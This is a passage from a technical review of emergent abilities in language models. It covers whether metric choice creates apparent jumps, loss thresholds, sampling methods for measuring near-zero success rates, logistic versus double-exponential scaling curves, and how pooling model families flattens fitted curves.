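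For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the models, so they analysed published results. They reasoned that if emergence is a property of particular tasks and models, it should appear under every reasonable metric. They applied the breakthroughness formula to the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics and found possible emergence under at most five. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had annotated by hand appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match.

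The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. If those two metrics score most of the tasks in the benchmark, they would account for most of the emergent abilities whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, so the absence of jumps under the other metrics is some evidence that the choice of metric produces them.

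They also warn about multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few curves should look abrupt by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

They then used the Brier score to rescore LaMDA's answers on tasks where its multiple-choice grade had jumped, and the jump disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks, excluding a fourth, on Swahili proverbs, because it showed no jump in multiple-choice grade either.

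In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported them before. The average error of small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the score rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when they had to classify several in a row correctly. A similar change of scoring had the same effect for convolutional networks that read handwritten digits.

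These experiments show that a metric can produce the pattern, but they can't establish that it did so in any particular language task. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under partial credit

The multiple-choice part of the argument is incomplete, because the metric alone does not explain why accuracy on a whole benchmark would jump. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model scores the correct option above every other option. Even if each question switches abruptly from wrong to right, accuracy jumps only if many questions switch within a narrow range of model sizes. Whether they do depends on the models and the questions.

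Some free-response tasks also reportedly show jumps under partial credit. The survey by Berti and colleagues cites four examples from Wei's appendix: modified arithmetic, identifying chemical elements, French-English translation and phonetic transcription. But the survey also reports that the BIG-bench team saw abrupt leaps disappear under partial credit on a group of tasks that included the first two, so the evidence is mixed.

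At least one reported jump in translation was in BLEU, a score based on the overlap of short word sequences with a reference translation. BLEU gives partial credit, but it is far from linear in per-token accuracy because it takes the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens. If each token is correct with probability p and errors are independent, these rates are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, so the score is roughly p^2.5, the same as exact match on an answer of two and a half tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed by simulation that BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence against their account.

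In a small recent experiment, Alpay and Alakkad gave nine models six problems whose answers had two fields. Eight models got none fully right, and the ninth got all six. The jump remains with partial credit, where the eight models scored at most 1 out of 6 and the ninth scored 6. This is evidence against Alpay and Alakkad's explanation that the jump comes from requiring both fields to be correct. The models also came from different developers, in no particular order of size, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of scale.

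### Thresholds in loss

The most substantial reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which plots scores against pre-training loss, so that θ is minus the loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, using the same data and nearly the same design, and tested them throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

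Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese collection of exam questions), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of mathematical word problems). The prompt format does not seem to explain the delay, because RACE, a reading-comprehension test with similar multiple-choice prompts, improved smoothly.

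Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The first showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved even before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement is not progress on the task. Consider a model that always gives option A a probability of 1. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, its average Brier score is 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores a much better 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models reached that only after the loss threshold.

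They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than a uniform guess. The smooth curve would then mostly show smaller models becoming less confidently wrong. This is a good objection, but it depends on a guess about how the scores were normalised.

Du and colleagues also object to using the loss on the correct option alone, because the loss on wrong options falls too as a model gets better at producing plausible text. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* had found that the loss on the correct option improved smoothly, but that it separated from the loss on wrong options only towards the end of training.

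The thresholds rest on only three training runs, because the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. The value of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer. They also did not test GSM8K with a continuous metric, although the answer-length effect should be largest there because its worked solutions are long.

Some of Schaeffer's later work supports the sceptics on multiple-choice questions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities of the listed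 options to add up to 1, and it fell further when they used accuracy.

Accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. If the correct option of four has a probability of 0.4, the model is right when the remaining 0.6 is evenly spread and wrong when one other option has all of it. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too. The Brier score also depends on them, so using it did not restore the lost predictability. This significantly qualifies the 2023 paper's claim that switching to a continuous metric reveals predictable improvement.

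### Whole answers, and metrics chosen afterwards

Users may not care about partial credit, even where it produces a smooth curve. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near one over a short period. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under a different metric but denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Exact match is the natural score for many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, because they take a chain of steps and one error can ruin the result.

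Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and larger tests for anyone who prefers exact match. They also concede that the best metric depends on what people want from the model. The two positions are therefore compatible, because a gradual gain in per-token accuracy can produce a sudden gain in usefulness that still matters to users.

Another complaint is that researchers choose the smoothing metric after seeing the jump. Relabelling the vertical axis can turn any rising curve into a straight line, so a smooth curve found in hindsight doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen the result. However, the Brier score dates from 1950, BIG-bench already reported it, and giving credit for nearly correct answers is an ordinary idea. The prediction about answer length also went beyond relabelling. Still, all of these tests used models that already existed. A better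 test would be to fix the metric and the curve in advance, forecast the exact-match score of a larger model, and then train that model.

### Steep, discontinuous or unpredictable

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how steep the curve is with whether it is continuous and whether anyone could have predicted it from smaller models.

Steepness, measured by the discrimination a, is a matter of degree and depends on both the metric and the axis. A discontinuous curve would need an infinite a, which no finite set of model sizes can establish. In Du and colleagues' formula, performance is zero until the loss reaches the threshold and then depends on the loss. They describe the subsequent climb as gradual and do not claim a discontinuity in this sense. Their curve has a corner at the threshold but can rise quite slowly after it. A logistic curve has no corner, but a slow start can look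 like one. On MMLU's 14,042 test questions, the standard error of a score near chance is about 0.4 percentage points, so a rise much smaller than that would be undetectable at any single checkpoint.

A smooth curve is not always predictable, because prediction also depends on what the forecaster knows. In the table of five-token answers above, the true curve is smooth and very gentle, but a forecaster who fitted a logistic to the models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters would predict 97% accuracy at 175 billion, when the true value is 69%. Fitting the double exponential instead would give the exact value. Barak raises the harder problem that nobody may know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it. In that case, someone could forecast the loss accurately and still not know which new tasks the next model will manage.

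Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. They then tested whether the models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace, counting only exact answers as correct. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose rapidly to above 60%. Validation loss, which is continuous, also showed sharp transitions, so exact-match scoring did not create the sharpness.

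Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited capacity. A small model reduces its loss most by learning general patterns of web text, and memorising biographies becomes worthwhile only once the gains from web text have shrunk enough. In their idealised theory, the best allocation of capacity can change discontinuously. The theory also predicts that the share of biographies needed to trigger memorisation follows a power law in model size. Experiments with the invented biographies and with facts from Wikipedia supported this prediction.

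The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites this kind of evidence in concluding that metric choice explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Some of its other examples are transitions within a single training run, plotted against training time, so they give no estimate of discrimination per unit of ln N. The biography results are plotted against model size, but they are unusually likely to show a sharp rise because every invented person appears equally often in the training data, which makes all the facts worth learning at about the same model size. Real facts differ enormously in how often they appear, so a benchmark that averages over them should rise more gradually.

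## Measuring success rates near zero, and a rival to the logistic curve

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that a test with too few questions can make small models appear to have no ability. The logistic curve approaches chance level but never reaches it, so it shows how far below the midpoint size models begin to appear this way.

### The detection limit

Take a test of 250 questions with five options each. Chance level is c = 0.2, and the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 250) = 0.025. By the usual convention, a score stands out if it is two standard errors above chance, which here means 5 points, or a score of 25%. The odds above chance at that score are

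(P − c) / (1 − P) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 1/15

On a logistic curve these odds equal (N/N50)^a. With a = 1, the ability therefore goes undetected until N reaches about a fifteenth of N50. If the midpoint size N50 is 15 billion parameters, every model below 1 billion will appear to lack the ability. The detection threshold is about a quarter of N50 for a = 2 and two fifths for a = 3.

Even this is optimistic, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would pass the threshold only about half the time. To pass it four times in five, the model needs a true rate of about 27%, which corresponds to a tenth of N50 when a = 1. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test 100 times as long would lower the limit only about tenfold.

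Open-ended tasks are much easier in this respect, because if guessing never works, a single correct answer proves that the success rate is above zero. A set of 250 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one success when P is 1.2%, which for a = 1 corresponds to about an eightieth of N50. This detection limit falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so 25,000 answers, many of which can be repeated attempts at the same question, would lower it to about 1/8,300 of N50.

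### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues turned this into a method called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024). They sample answers to a question until r of them are correct, then estimate the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. In practice r is 1 or 2. They stop after 10,000 samples on programming problems and after 100,000 on other tasks. Easy questions need few samples, so most of the sampling goes to hard ones.

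The maximum-likelihood estimate, r/K, is biased upwards because a lucky early success produces a very high value. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.01%, the average of 1/K is about nine times the true rate. With r = 2, the average of 2/K is about twice the true rate, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove the bias.

Steep curves also take the most compute to measure this way. A success takes 1/P samples on average, and the compute per sample is roughly proportional to model size N. In the lower tail of a logistic curve, P is proportional to N^a, so the compute needed for one success is roughly proportional to N^(1−a). This is the same at every small size if a = 1, but if a = 3, a model a tenth of the size needs 100 times as much.

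Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They trained the first series mostly on computer code and the second on code and other text. They then used the six smaller models in each series to forecast the success rate of the largest, using the double exponential curve from the previous section, P = 2^(−(N50/N)^g).

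They fitted this curve both to the average over a task and to each question separately. On some questions the small models never succeeded, so there was no success rate to fit. For these questions, the researchers forecast the loss on a reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using a relationship estimated from easier questions. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, minus the logarithm of the success rate was about 0.22 times the total loss. The factor would be 1 if only the reference program counted as correct, but many other programs also pass the tests. A total loss of 30 therefore implies a success rate of about 1 in 700, while the chance of reproducing the reference program itself is about 1 in 10 trillion. For questions about dates, which have essentially one right answer, the factor was 0.96.

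| Task and model series | Measured at 2.4 billion | Forecast from the average | Forecast from single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the forecast from single questions was off by only 0.05% of the measured value. That is the best of four results and partly luck, since the measured rate is not that precise. The last row is arguably more impressive. It covers Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability, which asks for the film that a string of emojis describes. With one attempt at each of the 41 questions, the 2.4-billion-parameter model would usually have scored zero, yet the forecasts came within 20% of its true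 rate. However, the extrapolation was short, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

The fitted curves are very gentle. For the first series on HumanEval, g is 0.29, equivalent to a discrimination of about 0.4, and the midpoint size is around 280 billion parameters, far larger than any model in the data. Curves for single questions can be much steeper, because averaging over questions of very different difficulty flattens the curve. On one easy problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% at 0.03 billion parameters to 80% at 1.5 billion, and a logistic curve fitted to the six rates has a ≈ 1.8. On a hard problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time.

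At the success rates near 1 in 100,000 that heavy sampling can measure, lucky guesses matter even on open-ended tasks. Hu and colleagues removed nine Emoji Movie questions because the film titles, such as "It", were common words that small models produced about as often as large ones. A random guess at a three-digit sum is right roughly once in 2,000 tries, so assuming a chance level of zero (c = 0) is safe only for success rates well above that.

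### Accelerated emergence

The double exponential becomes a straight line when log(−log P) is plotted against log N. Hu and colleagues define accelerated emergence as a downward bend in this line. The bend means that the exponent g increases with model size, so performance improves faster than the curve fitted to small models would predict.

They looked for this in eight BIG-bench tasks that require a model to learn an unusual rule from four examples, such as a new way of writing dates. Five of the eight curves bent downwards. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, which left too few points to judge the shape.

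They then considered two explanations for the acceleration. One was multi-step reasoning, in which every step must succeed. If each step follows its own double exponential and the success rates multiply, the combined curve bends the other way, because the steps that improve quickly drive the early gains and the slowest step then limits performance. Multi-step reasoning makes a task harder, but under these assumptions it can't explain the acceleration.

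The second explanation involves circuits, which are groups of components in a network that together carry out a computation. A model might have one circuit that works fairly early but improves slowly, and another that starts out worse but improves fast. If the model does as well as its better circuit, the curve bends downwards where the second circuit overtakes the first. A two-circuit curve fitted the data better than the plain double exponential. But a better fit was almost guaranteed, because the curve has four parameters instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models. Hu and colleagues describe their test of the hypothesis as superficial.

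A simpler possibility is that these tasks follow something closer to a logistic curve. On a logistic curve, the local value of g is

g = a(1 − P) / (−ln P)

This slope rises from 0.21a at a success rate of 1% to 0.72a at 50% and 0.95a at 90%. An ordinary logistic curve with constant discrimination, even if it is low, would therefore count as accelerated emergence. The label means a task departs from the double exponential in a particular direction, which is weak evidence that the ability appears sharply.

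High success rates are also hard to measure precisely, because each task had only 20 questions and sampling stopped after one or two successes. Small errors there have a large effect on the log(−log P) scale, where the change from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the change from 10% to 80%.

### How the two curves differ in the lower tail

The logistic and the double exponential are hard to tell apart near their midpoints but differ greatly far below them. With c = 0, the logistic success rate approaches (N/N50)^a, which is a straight line of slope a on log-log axes. The double exponential's slope on the same axes is g(−ln P), so the curve gets steeper as models get smaller. The table compares a logistic with a = 1 to a double exponential with the same midpoint and the same slope there (g = 0.72).

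| N / N50 | Logistic | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 22% |
| 1/10 | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| 1/30 | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| 1/100 | 1.0% | 0.0000005% |

A multiple-choice test distinguishes the two curves poorly. On the 250-question test above, a model at a tenth of N50 would be expected to score 27.3% under the logistic and 22.1% under the double exponential, a gap of about two standard errors. The difference is obvious on an open-ended task, where a model at a thirtieth of N50 would get about 32 of 1,000 answers right under the logistic and probably none under the double exponential.

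This comparison requires a known midpoint. If every available model is in the lower tail, either curve can fit any two rising success rates, so a third model size is needed to tell the curves apart. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size raises success from 0.1% to 1%. After another tenfold increase, the logistic predicts 9% and the double exponential 5%. After one more, the predictions are 51% and 13%. The third model could instead be a tenth the size of the smaller of the first two, but the predictions there are 0.01% and 0.003%, and it would take something like 100,000 samples to separate them.

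The comparison also has to be made one question at a time. If each question switches abruptly from failure to success at its own model size, and those sizes follow a logistic distribution in ln N, the average over questions is exactly a logistic curve. Truong and colleagues describe a related effect in repeated sampling. In theory, the chance of solving a single question improves exponentially with more attempts, but benchmark averages follow a power law because they include many extremely hard questions. A straight lower tail in a benchmark average may therefore reflect the spread of difficulties rather than any single question's curve.

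### A power law in log accuracy

The double exponential has also done well on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI used a power law in the logarithm of the pass rate to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from runs with up to a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested the idea much more widely. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. Their main formula, for models with 20 training tokens per parameter, is

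−log P = A / C^g

where C is training compute and A is a constant for each benchmark. This is again the double exponential, with compute in place of parameter count.

The 12 benchmarks include multiple-choice science questions, trivia, the mathematical word problems of GSM8K, and programming. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues replaced P with (P − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance level, so that chance scores 0 and a perfect score remains 1. On most of these they estimated c from ten tiny models instead of using one over the number of options. On SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, the tiny models averaged 30.4%, well above 25%. Using 25% as the chance level would credit those models with an ability they probably lack, and adding test questions would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

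They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across the 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible six-parameter curve did slightly worse, with an average error of 2.5 points.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared the formula with the two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the gap to errors in the first step that carry over into the second. The comparison seems to cover fewer benchmarks than they state, because the averages for the direct methods match those of just five multiple-choice benchmarks. The test is also a modest one for emergence, because at a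 fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, 6.7 times the compute means only about 2.6 times the parameters.

An extended version of the formula has separate terms for parameters and training tokens. Its published coefficients imply the following midpoints and discriminations per unit of ln N, at 20 tokens per parameter:

| Benchmark | Midpoint size | Discrimination at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 2.3 billion | 0.8 |
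| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2.6 billion | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 11 billion | 1.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37 billion | 0.5 |

All four benchmark averages rise gradually, including the one for GSM8K, where Du and colleagues had found a threshold in loss. The midpoint for HumanEval is extrapolated, since it falls at about twice the size of the largest model.

The results provide little evidence about whether the double exponential is better than the logistic. Krajewski and colleagues did not fit a logistic curve directly to the logarithm of compute. They also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when fitting their formula, because those scores were noisy. That is reasonable for forecasting, but it removes the part of the curve where the two shapes differ most.

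When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, but scores on eight other benchmarks still followed the formula. In another experiment, they let the formula's ceiling fall below 100% to allow for ambiguous or mislabelled questions. This reduced the error on HellaSwag from 3.0 points to 0.8, but gave an implausible ceiling of 51% on WebQS, a set of factual questions on which all the fitted models had scored far below 100%.

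### When every model scores near zero

Researchers can't leave out near-chance models if those are the only models they can afford, but a logistic curve fitted to them can be badly wrong. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted one to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' results on AIME, a mathematics competition. It predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. Repeated sampling helps, but it takes a lot of compute. To rank seven models with success rates between 0.06% and 0.81%, van Adrichem and colleagues drew 4,096 answers to each of 60 problems from every model.

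They propose making the questions easier instead. In one version, the prompt contains part of a worked solution, and in another, a stronger model influences each token. They then fit a single logistic curve to model scale and the amount of help together. In item-response terms, a hint lowers an item's difficulty and leaves its discrimination unchanged. Their measurements support this only approximately, but their forecasts are much better than those from an ordinary logistic fit. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of the true 25.9%, while an ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

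In the same experiments, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K without hints, over a more than 300-fold range of compute. Each score came from about 49,000 answers, so sampling error is negligible and doesn't explain the flat start. Many of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses, since the answers are often small whole numbers. Van Adrichem and colleagues added a constant floor to their logistic curve to allow for this. More samples would measure that floor more precisely, but would not necessarily show when the models begin to solve the problems.

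## Nineteen reasoning tasks and 4,395 open models: curves fitted to parameter count

Hu, Krajewski and their colleagues trained their own models, the largest with 17 billion parameters. Public leaderboards include thousands of models, some much larger, but their developers used different data and methods. Kearns fitted the three-parameter logistic curve to a collection of such models, with ln N in place of ability.

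### The data and the curve

The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested open models under the same conditions until March 2025. Kearns used the results on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-bench tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. Removing 181 models with incomplete results left 4,395, with between under 1 billion and over 140 billion parameters. The 19 tasks range from counting objects to identifying which of two sentences is sarcastic, and most have 250 questions.

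An item here is a whole task, treated as q equally hard questions. The number that a model answers correctly then follows a binomial distribution with mean qP, so the expected fraction correct is P, and the same curve describes a single question and the whole task.

Kearns estimated a and b for each task and calculated c from the number of answer options, which ranged from 2 to 19. Owen's earlier logistic fits, published in 2024, subtracted the chance level from the scores and added an adjustable offset. The test-theory curve stays between c and 1 without an offset. Hugging Face took the option letter with the highest probability as a model's answer, so every model answered every question and none could write out intermediate steps first. The lack of intermediate steps probably raised the midpoint size of tasks that need several steps.

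The assumption of equal difficulty is false for two tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. Kearns merged the versions of each task with three, five and seven objects. The number of answer options also rises from three to seven, so guessing scores 22.5% on average, but the fit sets c at one seventh, or 14.3%. A model that only guesses would therefore appear to be almost a tenth of the way from chance to ceiling. Both the merging and the low c make the fitted curve less steep than the curve for any one version.

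### How much size explains

The tasks differed in both difficulty and discrimination, and parameter count explained scores on some tasks much better than on others. It accounted for 52% of the variation in scores on Ruin names, which asks for the funniest one-letter change to the name of a film or band. It accounted for only 12% on Web of lies, which asks whether the last person in a chain of accusations is telling the truth.

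A low R² can come from a curve that hardly rises or from steep curves that rise at different model sizes in different families, so these R² values do not measure steepness. On a task with 250 questions, chance variation in a score is only about three percentage points, so it can't explain much of the scatter on tasks where scores are widely spread.

Kearns also measured how similarly each pair of tasks ranked the models. The average rank correlation was 0.64. It was highest, at 0.93, between two tasks about looking up properties in a list. One of the lowest correlations, 0.11, was between Web of lies and a task on whether sentences about sport are plausible. After subtracting the score predicted by each model's size, the average correlation was still 0.48, whereas it would be near zero if ability depended only on size. A model that beats the prediction for its size on one task tends to beat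 it on others, so ability varies considerably among models of equal size.

To describe this variation, Kearns built a "structured capabilities" model. It treats each score as a mixture of five underlying capabilities, which depend partly on ln N, plus an error specific to the task. Three of the five accounted for 91% of the variation that the tasks shared:

- The first mattered most for counting and simple parsing, and rose earliest with size.
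- The second mattered for sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes.
- The third mattered for tasks that require keeping track of several steps, and mostly the largest models had it.

Each successive capability began to rise at a larger model size and rose more steeply. This gives some support to the idea that multi-step reasoning appears late and fairly abruptly. But the capabilities are statistical summaries of these 19 tasks, and Kearns interpreted them after seeing which tasks grouped together.

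The evidence for a logistic shape is modest. When Kearns replaced a straight-line relationship between capabilities and scores with a logistic one in the versions that included size, a standard measure of misfit (RMSEA) fell from 0.089 to 0.068. A double exponential would probably also have fit better than the straight line.

### Predicting the highest scores

Kearns compared model size with two richer measures of ability as predictors of task scores. Kearns withheld one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, using either the structured model or principal components, a standard method of condensing many scores into a few. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the withheld task to fit the relationship between each predictor and the score, and the top 20% to test it.

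| Predictor | Error on the lower 80% | Error on the top 20% | Top 20%, leaving out Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count alone | 1.70 | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured model | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

The errors are mean squared errors, averaged over tasks, on a scale based on the logarithm of the odds above chance. This scale exaggerates differences near chance and near a perfect score. On a two-option task, a rise from 51% to 54% counts about as much as a rise from 75% to 90%.

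Parameter count was the worst of the three predictors on all 19 tasks, but the test put it at a disadvantage in two ways. The other two predictors used the same model's results on 18 similar tasks, which are available only once the model exists, whereas a developer knows its size in advance. The test models were also the ones with the highest scores, many of them because they were unusually good for their size. A curve fitted to the weaker models will predict scores that are too low for them, and this bias grows as the link between predictor and score weakens. The error for a typical new model would probably be smaller.

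The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Most of its lead came from Temporal sequences, a task that asks when a person could have been free during a day. A test that pairs the two errors for each task would be more sensitive, but its result on the published figures is also not significant (p ≈ 0.18).

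### Why models of the same size differ

Part of the scatter comes from training after the main run, when developers tune a model to follow instructions or do well at particular tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted how many entries on the same leaderboard descended from each base model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 alone had 633 descendants. These all have practically the same size and original training, so the differences between their scores come from later tuning. They also do little to determine a task's discrimination, which depends on comparing models of different sizes, so the 4,395 models are much less informative about discrimination than one would expect from their number.

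Zhang and colleagues found that tuning raised scores most on competition mathematics and on following formatting instructions, and much less on BIG-Bench Hard. For the tasks that Kearns studied, differences between the base models therefore probably matter more than tuning.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) breaks down the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, among 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Training compute explained 32% of the variation, and the developer's identity and the release period together explained another 21%. The remaining 47% was variation between individual models. Among models by major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile, even after adjustment for developer and period.

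One response is to give each family its own starting point. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) model a family's skill as a constant plus terms in the logarithms of parameter count and training tokens. The constant captures data quality, tuning and other traits particular to the family, while the slopes are the same for all families. In the notation of the first section, m varies between families but k does not. Testing one model is therefore enough to place a new family on the curve. This approach also assumes that the same task cannot be sharp in one family and gradual in another. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that ignoring systematic differences between families can make predictions less accurate.

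Newer models still show this scatter. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, reports a correlation of 0.82 between score and total parameter count across nine open models. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3, the model it was tuned from, although both have 2.8 trillion parameters. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored three models with about twice as many parameters.

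### How pooling flattens a curve

Pooling flattened the fitted curve in the earlier example of two families with steps at 5 billion and 20 billion parameters. The same problem is familiar in medical statistics, where patients are grouped in hospitals with different baseline risks. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give a standard approximation for it. Suppose that every family has discrimination a and that ln N50 follows a normal distribution across families with standard deviation s. The pooled discrimination is then approximately

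a_pooled = a / √(1 + 0.346 a²s²)

Pavlou and colleagues found that, in simulated hospital data with strong grouping, this adjustment gave predictions about as accurate as those from an exact calculation.

The next table applies the formula to language models. A typical factor of 3 means s = ln 3, so about two thirds of families have a midpoint size within a factor of 3 of the median.

| Discrimination within each family | Pooled, typical factor of 2 | Pooled, typical factor of 3 | Pooled, typical factor of 10 |
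|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.09 | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| Step function | 2.45 | 1.55 | 0.74 |

The pooled discrimination can't exceed about 1.7/s, however steep the individual curves are. If the scatter is typically a factor of 10, families in which the ability switches on at an exact size produce a pooled value of 0.74, and families with a = 4 produce 0.73. No realistic amount of data would distinguish these two cases. Even families with a = 1 would be hard to tell from a step with this much scatter.

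In practice the scatter is large. If size accounts for half of the variation in ability, ability at a fixed size varies as widely as size does across the models, with both measured in units of ln N. The 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found corresponds to a typical factor of about 4 in compute, even after removing differences between developers and periods. Kearns's curves are therefore good evidence that abilities rise gradually across the population of open models, but they can't show whether any of the 19 abilities appears sharply within a model family.

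The formula assumes that a family's advantage is unrelated to its size, which is doubtful for this leaderboard. In Zhang and colleagues' counts, no commonly used base model before July 2024 had fewer than 2 billion parameters, but more than 200 entries in early 2025 started from base models that small. If newer models are also better for their size, the pooled curve is too high at the small end, which makes the curve even flatter.

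Differences in difficulty between questions have the same effect as differences between families. If the difficulties of a task's questions are normally distributed, s is their standard deviation, and the formula gives the discrimination of the task average. In a pooled fit to whole tasks, the two sources of scatter add up.

Researchers can avoid the flattening caused by pooling model families if they convert each model's score to log-odds before fitting. On that scale, a family's advantage shifts its points up or down by a constant, which adds noise but does not change the expected slope. Mertens and colleagues did this after correcting for guessing, and found that a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, a discrimination of 0.34 per unit of ln C. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% of the way between chance and ceiling would take about 370,000 times the compute. Pooling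 families therefore does not explain the gentle rise of the MMLU-Pro average, although the spread of difficulties among its questions still contributes to it.

The results of Mertens and colleagues weakly favour the double exponential over the logistic. When they split 122 models from major developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 per tenfold increase in compute in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. On the log-odds scale, a logistic curve has the same slope everywhere, whereas the slope of a double exponential declines as scores rise. But outsiders estimated the compute of several large closed models, and errors in the compute of the largest models would also flatten the upper half.

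### Difficulty drifts with time

Better training methods could move a response curve to smaller scales, make it steeper, or both. Mertens and colleagues found a clear shift to smaller scales. A model from the year ending in September 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match the MMLU-Pro score of a model from July 2024 to March 2025. On the compute axis, b fell by ln 7.5, or about 2. N50 falls by the same factor of 7.5 if developers train on a fixed number of tokens, and by a factor of 2.7 if tokens grow in proportion to parameters.

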